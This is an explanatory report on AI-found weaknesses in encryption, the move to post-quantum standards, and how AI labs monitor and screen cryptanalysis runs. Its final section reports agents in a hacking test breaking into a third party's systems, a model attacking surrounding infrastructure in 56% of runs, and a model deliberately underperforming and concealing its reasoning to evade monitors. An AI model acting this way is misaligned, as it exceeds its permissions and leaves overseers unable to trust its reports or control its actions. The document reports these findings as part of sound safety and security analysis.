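The hardware does not exist either. 每日天使 cites an estimate by the internet company Cloudflare that the attack needs at least billions of logical qubits, the reliable units that engineers hope to build by combining many error-prone ones. Published designs for factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number need only thousands of logical qubits. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes an MIT cryptographer who said the attack would take quantum computers "larger than the Earth". Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) adds that it would run for longer than the life of the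 galaxy. The time would be far longer than that, since a machine doing 10^18 operations a second would need about 10^275 years to do 2^1000 operations.

These figures give the computing resources that one algorithm needs, as experts understood them on the day it was released, and do not prove that ML-KEM is secure.

### Stronger foundations for unstructured lattices

Anthropic also reported that its models found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, structured or unstructured, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. Negative results are stronger evidence of security if the search was long and varied, so CIRG urges AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

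The other three papers contain positive results about reductions, which are proofs that anyone who could solve one problem could also solve another. In 2005 the computer scientist Oded Regev gave a reduction that made LWE a credible basis for encryption. He proved that anyone who could solve random LWE instances could use a quantum computer to solve the hardest instances of two lattice problems, GapSVP and SIVP. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether a lattice has a very short vector, and SIVP is the problem of finding a full set of fairly short vectors that point in independent directions.

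The second Anthropic paper adds the most natural lattice problem to this list, which is to find a single vector that is close to the shortest. An efficient attack on LWE would therefore also solve that problem, again with the help of a quantum computer. Cryptographers have tried to find short vectors for decades, so the new reduction ties LWE to a well-tested problem.

Regev's reduction left open whether LWE is harder than SIVP or equally hard. The third paper settles this for small errors by proving that, with a quantum computer, an efficient solution to either problem yields an efficient solution to the other. This helps defenders because LWE with small errors cannot be easy unless SIVP is, but it also means that a breakthrough on SIVP would break LWE with small errors.

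The fourth paper constructs public-key encryption that is secure if GapSVP is hard, and the proof does not need a quantum computer. This version of GapSVP is the problem of distinguishing a lattice whose shortest vector is short from one whose shortest vector is roughly n times longer, where n is the number of dimensions. A smaller ratio makes the two cases harder to distinguish, so a scheme based on a smaller ratio rests on a safer assumption.

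CIRG considers the reductions and the failed searches together "meaningful evidence" that mainstream unstructured systems can resist quantum attacks. But the reductions assume, without proof, that finding short vectors is hard. They are also asymptotic, so they don't determine how strong FrodoKEM is at its actual size. The main paper's attack likewise doesn't determine the strength of ML-KEM-512.

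### How much confidence the standards should lose

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic still describes ML-KEM and ML-DSA as two of "the strongest public key algorithms available". But the company says the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, on which both algorithms depend. The statements are compatible because the first is about known attacks and the second is about attacks that someone might develop from these results.

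Aaronson (2026) initially went further in *Now It Can Be Told*, a post written before the paper was public. He concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard" and expected the field to fall back on generic lattices. When NIST chose its structured schemes in 2022, he had asked why it would "dance on the ledge" instead of accepting larger keys, and he never got a fully satisfying answer.

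Aaronson revised this assessment after seeing the paper. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces his update, in which he said the most important new information was that the required computation grows exponentially with rank. The effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that growth. His first conclusion holds when the rank is fixed and n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed and increase the rank.

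Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer at the University of Michigan and a member of CIRG, was troubled by the size of the gap between theory and practice. 每日天使 paraphrased him as calling it uncomfortable and largely new territory for cryptography. Designers are used to attacks that improve in theory and in practice roughly together. They have little experience with an attack that transforms the theory of a problem but needs more than 2^1000 operations on the problem's smallest practical instance.

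CIRG thinks it "reasonable to expect" improvements soon, and says the key question is whether they will make practical systems easier to break. An attack can improve a great deal and still be impractical, as Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm improved within days of its release without becoming practical. Sieving became practical only after almost two decades of human work. AI systems may shorten such a process, but nobody has shown that this attack can become practical as sieving did.

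Ryan advises people who already use the standards to "do nothing" for now. An organization that rushes to replace its keys or algorithms could expose data by mistake, which Ryan considers a greater risk than the new attack. ML-KEM is already part of TLS, the major browsers, OpenSSH, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage. Few systems use ML-DSA yet, although some have begun to sign software and certificates with it.

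CIRG's recommendations are mainly for those who are still choosing. It advises them to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also advises them to pick the highest security level each application can support. For ML-KEM and ML-DSA, that means a larger k, which helps against both the old attacks and the new one.

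CIRG also encourages hybrid encryption, but the usual hybrid would not help against this attack. Aaronson argued that the result poses no imminent danger because the attack needs a quantum computer, its constants are huge, and current systems don't use Module-LWE encryption on its own. The third reason is the weakest. Browsers typically combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve key exchange, which would protect users if someone broke ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, but a quantum computer large enough for Anthropic's algorithm would easily break the elliptic curve too. Protecting against a quantum attack on structured lattices would require a second post-quantum scheme based on different mathematics.

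NIST has already selected one such scheme, HQC, as a backup for ML-KEM. HQC relies on error-correcting codes, which were originally a way to repair messages damaged in transmission. CIRG wants NIST and other bodies to standardize more alternatives with different designs, even if they are less efficient. NIST had not commented on Anthropic's results when Ryan wrote on 1 December. Ryan expected it to take weeks or months to work out what the results mean for the standards.

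## Undisclosed weaknesses in encryption now in use, and the work of replacing it

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that, unlike HAWK or the seven-round version of AES, people use every day. The companies have said that the flaws are mathematical and that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. They have not named the algorithms or said how much computing an attack would take. Governments had already begun slowly replacing today's public-key cryptography because of quantum computers, and they now want organizations to finish sooner.

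### From the NSA's warning to the labs' statement

By the end of November, rumours of a secret break in encryption had circulated for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November seemed to explain the rumours. Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and sets cryptographic rules for the government's classified and military networks, warned about a different problem.

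The NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of the networks it calls national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency said the reason was that "frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in use (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for advanced AI. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

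On the same day the NSA also signed a calmer statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. In the text on the NSA website, the three agencies judged that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", but asked industry and government to upgrade quickly. That night eight companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) endorsed the government's guidance. Their two-sentence text, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), does not mention any discovery.

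On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organizations to speed up their planned transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement of confidence seems to refer to the published lattice papers, not to the findings the companies had disclosed privately.

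Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that there was a separate discovery. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. The NCSC also told the newspaper that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use, other than the lattice-based ones.

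The specialist reporters Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* on 2 December that it was unclear whether the NSA's warning referred to Anthropic's lattice research. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had meant the companies' unpublished discoveries, which are unrelated to the lattice papers. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

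### What is public and what is not

The table combines the labs' statement with those of the US agencies and the NCSC.

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| What kind of flaw is it? | A weakness in the underlying mathematics that has always existed |
| Does it affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No |
| Is it an immediate threat to the public? | No |
| When did the labs find it? | "In recent months"; they are withholding the exact timelines |
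| Which algorithms does it affect? | Some that are now in use; no names |
| How do the attacks work? | Withheld |
| How much computing, memory or data would an attack need? | Not stated |
| Would an attack need a quantum computer? | Not stated |
| Did the two labs find the same weakness? | Not stated |

The labs wrote that they "separately found weaknesses", which could mean that they found the same flaw in different ways or that they found two different flaws. Which of these is true affects how much weight to give their agreement. If both found the same flaw within months, other laboratories with similar models could probably find it too. If the flaws are different, the older cryptography has more than one problem.

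Two rival companies and two governments have now vouched for the discoveries, so there is little reason to doubt they exist. But nobody has published anything an outside cryptographer could check, and the NCSC's confirmation relied at least partly on an NSA briefing. Outsiders therefore have much weaker evidence than they had for the attack on HAWK, which anyone with a large server could run.

Outsiders have tried to guess which systems are affected, mostly from the NSA's guidance, which lists algorithms for operators to look for. Several suspect particular elliptic curves, while Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too. Neither lab has confirmed any of these guesses, and Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened.

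### A "significant threat" that is not "immediate and widespread"

The NSA warned that the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, were a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. A statement it signed with two other agencies the same day reads very differently. Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough*, reported that the announcements added to a sense of confusion and mixed messages.

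The two descriptions can both be true. The agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. Their wording allows for an attack that becomes practical only after some years, or one so expensive that only a government could use it, against a few targets. Whitehouse and the labs went a little further by denying an immediate threat without the qualifier "widespread", though the labs spoke only of a threat "to the public".

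Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, explains that cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than they expected, even if nobody can use the weakness against a working system. A fall from 128 to 112 bits of security would be such a break. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Two days later, the labs confirmed weaknesses but did not report that anyone could decrypt real traffic, so their statement did not contradict these experts.

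The NSA was also addressing an unusual audience. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, writes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the agency has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, whereas he doesn't much care whether someone can read his Amazon purchase history by then. An attack decades away can therefore be a serious problem for the NSA even if it hardly matters to an ordinary shopper.

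The mathematician Michele Mosca popularized a simple rule for calculating how long the old encryption must hold. Suppose data must stay secret for x years and replacing the encryption takes y years. Data sent just before the switch must stay secret until x + y years from now. If an attack becomes practical sooner, an eavesdropper who kept a recording can read at least some of the data while it still matters. For a system that switches in 2035, the old encryption would have to hold until 2110 to protect a 75-year secret, but only until 2036 to protect a password that its owner changes every year.

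People close to the subject differed more in tone than in advice. Prince, whose company had received a briefing, called the matter urgent. Soghoian reports that Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the transition a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Joyce's description fits the public evidence better, since every organization that has confirmed the weaknesses is planning in months or years. But outsiders cannot judge how quickly the attacks might improve, and the companies warn that "American labs are not the only research labs".

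### Finding the old algorithms

Replacing encryption starts with an inventory, because few organizations know everywhere they use cryptography. A single company may rely on public-key algorithms in its website, staff login cards, remote-access software, backups and the signatures on its software updates. Many of these come from suppliers, and the company never chose their algorithms.

The White House budget office published detailed instructions for this work in June, two days after President Trump signed an executive order on the subject. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) directs civilian federal agencies to inventory their cryptography with automated tools, because searching by hand is often inadequate. One tool checks each program's list of components for cryptographic libraries, another searches the code for cryptographic functions, and a third monitors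 the network to see which algorithms machines use when they connect. The results go into a central record called a cryptographic bill of materials.

No single tool is enough, because a purchased device may come without a list of components and a network scanner cannot detect a signature check that happens entirely inside a machine. Agencies also have to ask their suppliers and cloud providers what cryptography they use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, gave similar advice to organizations outside the US government, telling them to make sure they understand their cloud provider's plans.

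In its guidance, the NSA asks operators to record the algorithms each system uses for key agreement, signatures and certificates, and to look especially for any that are not on the agency's approved lists. Vought encourages civilian agencies to treat every public-key algorithm as vulnerable to quantum computers unless they are sure it is resistant. An organization that follows this rule will eventually replace all its older public-key algorithms, so it doesn't need to know which ones the labs have weakened, though knowing would help it decide which systems to replace first.

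### Deciding what comes first

Vought gives priority to three groups of systems: those whose failure would do severe damage, those the government has designated as high-value, and any others that hold highly sensitive data or are particularly exposed to quantum attacks. He suggests including systems that control who can log in and any that hold data likely to remain sensitive in 2030.

In the priority systems, agencies are to replace key agreement first and signatures a year later. An eavesdropper can record a key agreement today and break it whenever an attack becomes available, so every year of delay adds to the recordings that could later be broken. Forging a signature to impersonate a website works only while the website still accepts that kind of signature, so replacing signatures even one day before forgery becomes possible is enough to prevent this kind of impersonation.

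This order made sense when the only expected threat was a quantum computer, whose progress outsiders could follow to some extent. It is harder to defend if an undisclosed attack could run on ordinary computers, because a forger might then need no new hardware and give no warning. The companies have not said whether such an attack could. Either way, owners of equipment that will rely on one signature key for decades have reason to treat signatures as urgent.

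For national security systems, the NSA has already chosen the replacements. Stern (2026) listed them in conference slides in March: ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on keys, ML-DSA-87 for signatures and AES with a 256-bit key for encrypting data. The first two are the largest and strongest versions of their standards. Software signatures may use two older methods built only from hash functions. Stern expected no major revisions to the list, and the guidance of 2 December did not change the lattice-based standards on it.

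### Are the new standards a safer place to go?

The obvious objection is that the NSA is moving people from old, well-studied algorithms to newer ones. Schneier had this reaction when he read the warning, reasoning that AI cryptanalysis ought to threaten the post-quantum algorithms more because they had received far less study. Two days earlier, the lattice papers had also lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

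An algorithm's age is evidence of its security only to the extent that attacks on it have failed, and the labs have now reported successful attacks on some older algorithms. The best published attack on the new standards would need what Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a cryptographer at Cornell, called "science-fiction-level resources". He told Shao that it still deserves attention because it contains algorithmic ideas that cryptographers had not known about. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who co-led the design of two of NIST's standards, thinks the gap to a practical attack is so wide that no one can yet name a single breakthrough that would close it.

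On the published evidence, the new standards are more secure than whichever older algorithms the labs have weakened, but that could change. SIKE also looked sound to many specialists until researchers broke it on a laptop, and the labs have not fully disclosed how extensively they used their models to try to break ML-KEM. An organization that distrusts both the old and the new algorithms can use them together.

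### Hybrid encryption

A hybrid key exchange runs an old method and a new one side by side. In TLS 1.3, the browser's opening message contains two key shares, one for an elliptic curve and one for ML-KEM. The server answers both, which gives each side two shared secrets. Each side joins the secrets and feeds the result into a function that produces the session keys. An attacker who discovers only one of the secrets learns nothing useful about those keys.

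Organizations adopting ML-KEM for key exchange can keep the protection of an older elliptic-curve method alongside it by sending about 3% more data. With ML-KEM-768, the browser sends 1,184 bytes and the server returns 1,088, for a total of 2,272. A common elliptic-curve exchange adds 32 bytes in each direction.

Hybrids have already proved useful once. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a combination of SIKE and an elliptic curve on real connections. When researchers broke SIKE in 2022, the elliptic curve still protected any traffic an eavesdropper had recorded during the test, all of which would have become readable if SIKE had been used alone.

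The value of a hybrid depends on its two halves failing independently. In a hypothetical case where each half independently had a one-in-ten chance of failing within some period, the chance of both failing would be one in a hundred. Independence is doubtful, however, when the same AI systems can attack both halves. Only the ML-KEM half would help against a large quantum computer. If the labs' undisclosed weaknesses affect the older half of a hybrid, that half adds less protection than its users assumed, but the hybrid is still no easier to break than ML-KEM alone.

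Signatures need more care. A hybrid signature consists of two signatures on the same data, and the recipient must reject the data unless both are valid. A program that accepts either one is only as secure as the weaker algorithm, because an attacker can choose which to forge. The new algorithm also accounts for most of the combined signature's size. Elliptic-curve signatures typically take 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420. Vought's estimate of one to two kilobytes for ML-DSA is too low.

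Vought calls hybrids "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and asks agencies to weigh their risks before using them. Hybrids need more code, which creates more places for mistakes, and someone will eventually have to remove the older algorithm. The NSA had long been unenthusiastic for similar reasons, but its December guidance includes instructions for setting up a hybrid key exchange. A commentator quoted by Schneier sees this as a sign of haste, since a hybrid is the most widely available option. For key exchange, adding 64 bytes seems worthwhile to protect against an unexpected break in ML-KEM. The case for hybrid signatures is weaker, because an organization worried about lattice-based cryptography could use SLH-DSA instead. This third NIST standard relies only on hash functions, but its signatures are large, roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes.

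### Making the next replacement easier

The last change of public-key algorithm was slow. RSA was the only practical choice when the commercial internet began in about 1994. Bellovin recounts that the NSA urged people to move to elliptic curves in 2005 because they are more efficient and need smaller keys. Ten years later many had still not moved, and the agency advised them not to spend much on doing so because quantum-resistant algorithms were coming. NIST finished the first standards for these algorithms in 2024.

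Crypto-agility is meant to shorten this process by separating the choice of algorithm from the software that uses it. Vought describes several ways to do this:

- Programmers can use libraries that accept new algorithms as plug-ins. OpenSSL has worked this way since version 3.
- The choice of algorithm can sit in a configuration file, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new release of the program.
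- Protocols can let two machines compare the algorithms they support and pick one they share, as TLS does.
- The equipment that creates and stores keys has to handle the new kinds as well as the old.

When two machines negotiate which algorithm to use, an attacker who can interfere with the connection may trick them into choosing the weakest one they share. This is called a downgrade attack. During a transition, most machines have to keep accepting old algorithms so that they can talk to machines that have not switched. The new algorithm gives full protection only after an administrator turns the old ones off, and Vought wants devices to let administrators do this.

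Agility also helps because the replacements may turn out to have flaws. If someone finds a serious flaw in ML-KEM in 2030, an organization that can replace it by changing a setting will be able to respond much more easily than one that has built it permanently into its products. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a company that sells tools for managing certificates, told Otto that installing cryptography once and forgetting about it is no longer good enough. Keyfactor profits from this advice, but the last twenty years support it.

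### Testing before the switch

Larger keys can cause failures in equipment that people don't usually think of as cryptographic. When Google turned on a hybrid key exchange by default in its Chrome browser in 2024, some connections failed even though the encryption worked correctly. The larger keys made the opening message too long for a single network packet, and some servers and security devices could not read a message that arrived in two pieces.

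Vought's schedule leaves 2027 and 2028 for pilots and early migrations, so that agencies can revise their plans before they switch the remaining priority systems. A useful pilot checks that the new algorithm works and that the system rejects the old one when configured to. It also measures performance on slower links and older devices, where larger messages matter most, and includes a way to revert if something fails.

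Soghoian worries that alarm will lead organizations to cut this stage short. He compares the situation to the year 2000 problem, when organizations worldwide had to correct software that stored years as two digits, but without the years of planning and testing they had then. A hurried change can take an important system offline, and he cites a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air traffic regulator, as a warning about network changes. In 2027, most users are more likely to be harmed by an outage from a careless upgrade than by decryption through an attack that its discoverers do not consider an immediate threat. Horne also recommended a "measured approach" for most users and systems.

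### The deadlines

| Organization | What must change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must use approved quantum-resistant algorithms | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, with critical ones earlier | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US civilian agencies | Support for TLS 1.3 or a successor | 2 January 2030 |
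| US civilian agencies | Key agreement on priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US civilian agencies | Signatures on priority systems | 2031 |
| US civilian agencies | Remaining systems | 2035 |
| US national security systems | All systems | 2035 |

Under Vought's memo, federal agencies must remove as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by the end of 2030, but they have another year for signatures on priority systems and until 2035 for everything else. These different dates explain why Otto describes the June order as moving the deadline from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish. The 2035 date for national security systems comes from a separate 2022 policy, according to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

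The purchasing rule comes first because equipment bought today may stay in use for many years. NSA officials warned that some of it may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). A rule about purchases also costs less than one about existing systems, since a buyer can choose a different product.

The labs know what weaknesses they found, and their own deadline is one of the few public clues to how seriously they take them. They moved it from several years away to the first half of 2027, when federal agencies will still be running pilots under the official schedule. This suggests that the labs consider several years too long but do not think they must act within weeks. The deadline is an imperfect guide, because AI companies run mostly modern software that is easier to update than a government's older systems, and because a slow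 response to their own discovery would have looked bad.

Vought gave agencies 120 days to submit their plans, making them due on 22 October. Those plans predate the December warning, and their timetable is based on the assumption that the main danger is a quantum computer that may arrive in the coming decade. The dates are likely to change. According to Soghoian, NIST is assessing whether the current vulnerable standards are still adequate and will soon publish a faster timeline for retiring them. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) already describes the start of 2031 as the shared goal of the American and British authorities.

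### What replacement cannot repair

New encryption does not protect traffic that someone has already recorded. The NSA believes adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and the owner of the data cannot get the copies back.

The damage depends on what the recordings contain. Changing a password makes a recorded copy useless, but a diagnosis or an informant's name cannot be changed. Traffic that browsers have already sent using a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve is safer, because the labs' findings do not affect ML-KEM. Each connection that switches to such a hybrid stops adding to the recorded traffic that an attacker could later decrypt, which is the main reason to replace key agreement before a practical attack exists.

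Some devices cannot be updated. Many check the signature on their software with a public key permanently stored in a chip at the factory. If that signature algorithm fails, an attacker can sign malicious software that the device will accept, and the maker cannot send a trustworthy correction because the device would check it with the same failed algorithm. Vought tells agencies to find systems that cannot support post-quantum or hybrid cryptography and prioritize them for replacement or retirement.

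Until they can do that, owners can partly protect a device by disconnecting it from outside networks or placing it behind a newer machine that encrypts its traffic with better algorithms. In its guidance, the NSA also suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit number, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded. Matishak and Martin quote the NSA's warning that buying unprotected equipment now could later "require costly hardware replacement".

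Bitcoin's public ledger is a permanent record of every transfer since 2009, and anyone who can produce a valid signature for a coin can spend it. Many of the earliest entries show the owner's full public key, while some later formats show only a short fingerprint of it until the owner spends the coin. If someone learned to calculate private keys from public ones, they could steal the coins whose public keys are exposed, and nobody could erase those keys from every copy of the ledger.

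Four wallets that had been inactive since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 coins to newer address formats on 3 December, hours after the NSA's warning, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. Their owners have not explained why. Moving coins to a format that hides the public key helps only until the owner spends them, which reveals the key. A lasting fix requires a new signature algorithm, which Bitcoin's users would have to agree on because no single organization runs the ledger. Even then, people who have lost their private keys could not move their coins to safety.

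Signed contracts and archived records are easier to save, if their keepers act in time. Once anyone can forge an old kind of signature, a genuine signature from 2020 looks the same as one forged in 2035 and backdated to 2020. An archive can prevent this by adding a new signature and a reliable timestamp to each document while the old signatures still count as evidence.

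## How laboratories can screen what discovery systems produce

Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses they announced on 5 December while testing unreleased models, so they could decide who would see the findings. A laboratory can make such decisions when researchers choose a problem, while the model works on it, and when someone sorts, stores or publishes the results. If it releases the model, it also has to decide what the model will help outsiders do. AI companies have published a good deal about monitoring their models and limiting what customers can do with them, but almost nothing about recognizing when a new piece of mathematics weakens encryption, which is probably the hardest step.

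### What the safety frameworks cover

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, which sets out how capable a model can become before its developer must add protections. Their definitions of dangerous cyber abilities cover breaking into computer systems but do not mention cryptanalysis.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which it was still developing. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the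 definition, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards.

All of OpenAI's evidence for this rating concerned software. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company recommends moderately strict protection for such a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), partly because automated defence could limit the damage if someone stole them. That reasoning is stronger for software bugs, which programmers can often correct in days, than for flaws in an algorithm's mathematics, because replacing an algorithm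 takes years.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage sensitive work, and one concerns AI that automates research in fields important to international security. Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own. Yet according to an outside reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), cyber was the biggest driver of change in the risk report Anthropic issued under this policy in August. Cryptanalysis seems to fit the threshold on automated research, but Anthropic does not list it among the examples and for now tests only AI research.

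Anthropic restricts cybersecurity work on its public models, which provides some protection despite the missing threshold. A larger gap is that all three frameworks rate models, while a lab running a discovery system has to judge individual results. A model that failed at nearly every attempt to break encryption would fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level, but one success against a widely used algorithm could put billions of people's data at risk.

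### Choosing the problems

Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time to act. The two main targets of Anthropic's July work were safe to break because neither was in use. Neither company has published rules about who may start a cryptanalysis run or which targets need approval.

A lab could write such rules fairly easily. Most mathematical problems would need no approval. A cryptographer and a security officer could approve a run in advance if it involves a problem that encryption depends on, such as factoring, or works directly on a cipher in use. They could also set up restricted storage for the results before the run starts. Otherwise, a serious attack may end up in a folder that the whole company can read.

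Such a list covers only the obvious cases. It might well have left out the Exponential Time Hypothesis, whose refutation led within weeks to a theoretical attack on structured lattices. A model may also change direction during a run, as Mythos Preview tried to do with AES.

Anthropic and OpenAI reject the option of avoiding cryptanalysis altogether, citing Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument is partly convincing, because the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone looks for them. But a lab that finds an attack also creates a description of it that someone could steal, so the case for searching depends on whether the lab can keep the results safe.

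### Monitoring a run

While developing the AES attack, Mythos Preview generated about a billion tokens (fragments of words), or roughly 1.5 million pages. Nobody can read that much, so other AI systems have to do most of the monitoring.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a system inside the company. The system covers all internal work in which an Astra model uses tools, including the model's written reasoning, and alerts people who can stop the work. Anthropic aims for "eyes on everything", which means logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. The company describes goals of this kind as public targets, not hard commitments.

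After agents taking a hacking test broke into a third party's systems, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in the original evaluation. Without its usual safeguards, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in tests may still be unreliable in other settings.

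These monitors mainly check for models that exceed their instructions. If researchers ask a model to find a way to weaken a cipher and it succeeds, it has broken no rule, so the monitor may not flag it. A monitor for discoveries would need to check runs for claims of progress on problems that encryption depends on. In most cases the lab could let the run finish, but move its files to restricted storage and call a reviewer.

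Cryptanalysis is easier to isolate than many other tasks. Researchers can generate their own keys for the model to attack and give it a local copy of the published papers, so the model needs no access to the internet or to anyone else's systems.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating details. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately perform badly without being detected. If a model did this in a cryptanalysis test, the lab would underestimate what it could break. However, OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors.

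Screening systems can also fail for ordinary reasons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a gap in the company's screening for chemical and biological risks that the company did not notice for eleven months.

### Sorting the results

None of the three frameworks explains how a company would search a collection as large as OpenAI's 730 mathematics manuscripts for results that weaken encryption, or who would make the decision.

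Laboratories would make better use of the few specialists available if they asked what a result would affect before checking whether it is correct. Checking the AES attack took two researchers nearly a month, but a cryptographer can usually tell what a theorem would weaken, if true, long before anyone knows whether it is true. Only results with serious consequences would then need urgent checking, and the lab could restrict access to them until the checking was finished.

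Suppose five of 700 manuscripts have security consequences, and an AI screen catches four of them but also flags one in twenty of the others. Specialists would have to examine about 39 manuscripts to find the four, and the fifth would go unnoticed. A small team could review that many, so the missed result is the greater concern.

A screen can easily miss a mathematical result that does not look like an attack. On its own, the missing step in the attack on HAWK could have passed for pure algebra, but van Gent and Pulles had already proved what an attacker could do with it. Cryptography papers contain many such reductions. A lab could collect them and have a model compare each new result with the collection. This would probably have flagged the HAWK step. It would miss connections that nobody has published, so the lab would have to rescreen its older results as new papers appeared.

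Discoveries can also come out of routine tests. OpenAI measured how well Astra could exploit 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the maintainers. Labs therefore need to screen output from tests as well as from research projects.

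The shortage of experts has no quick solution. Anthropic predicted in July that human researchers would become a bottleneck in academic cryptography, as they already were in fixing software bugs. It consulted academics about the July attacks and showed the lattice papers to CIRG two weeks before publication. A lab could go further by setting up a group of outside cryptographers who agree to confidentiality in advance, so that reviewers are ready when it discovers something dangerous. Each extra reviewer makes a leak more likely, but a lab that relies only on its own staff may not recognize a dangerous discovery.

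### Storage and access

Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to their December findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Protecting the models matters because restricting a paper does little good if hundreds of employees can ask the same model to find the attack again. OpenAI encrypts its saved copies of Astra and limits who can use them.

The code, the failed attempts and the model's written reasoning can be sensitive too. Anthropic published the reasoning behind the main idea of its AES attack, which was acceptable because the attack threatened nobody. If an attack worked against a system in use, the reasoning behind it could be almost as valuable to an attacker as the finished method.

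The companies differ on how much to restrict their own staff. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model to outsiders, and considers baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insiders. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to stop even a malicious employee with the highest level of access from getting significant help in causing a catastrophe. Those controls would also apply to the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone, arguing that the world could become less safe if one company pauses while less careful ones continue.

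In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced new safeguards on both their internal and commercial models. Google DeepMind's assessment dates from April, before the attack on HAWK, and is hard to defend for a model that can weaken encryption that is already in use. An employee who has passed a background check could still copy a method that fits on a few pages and is much easier to smuggle out than a model's weights.

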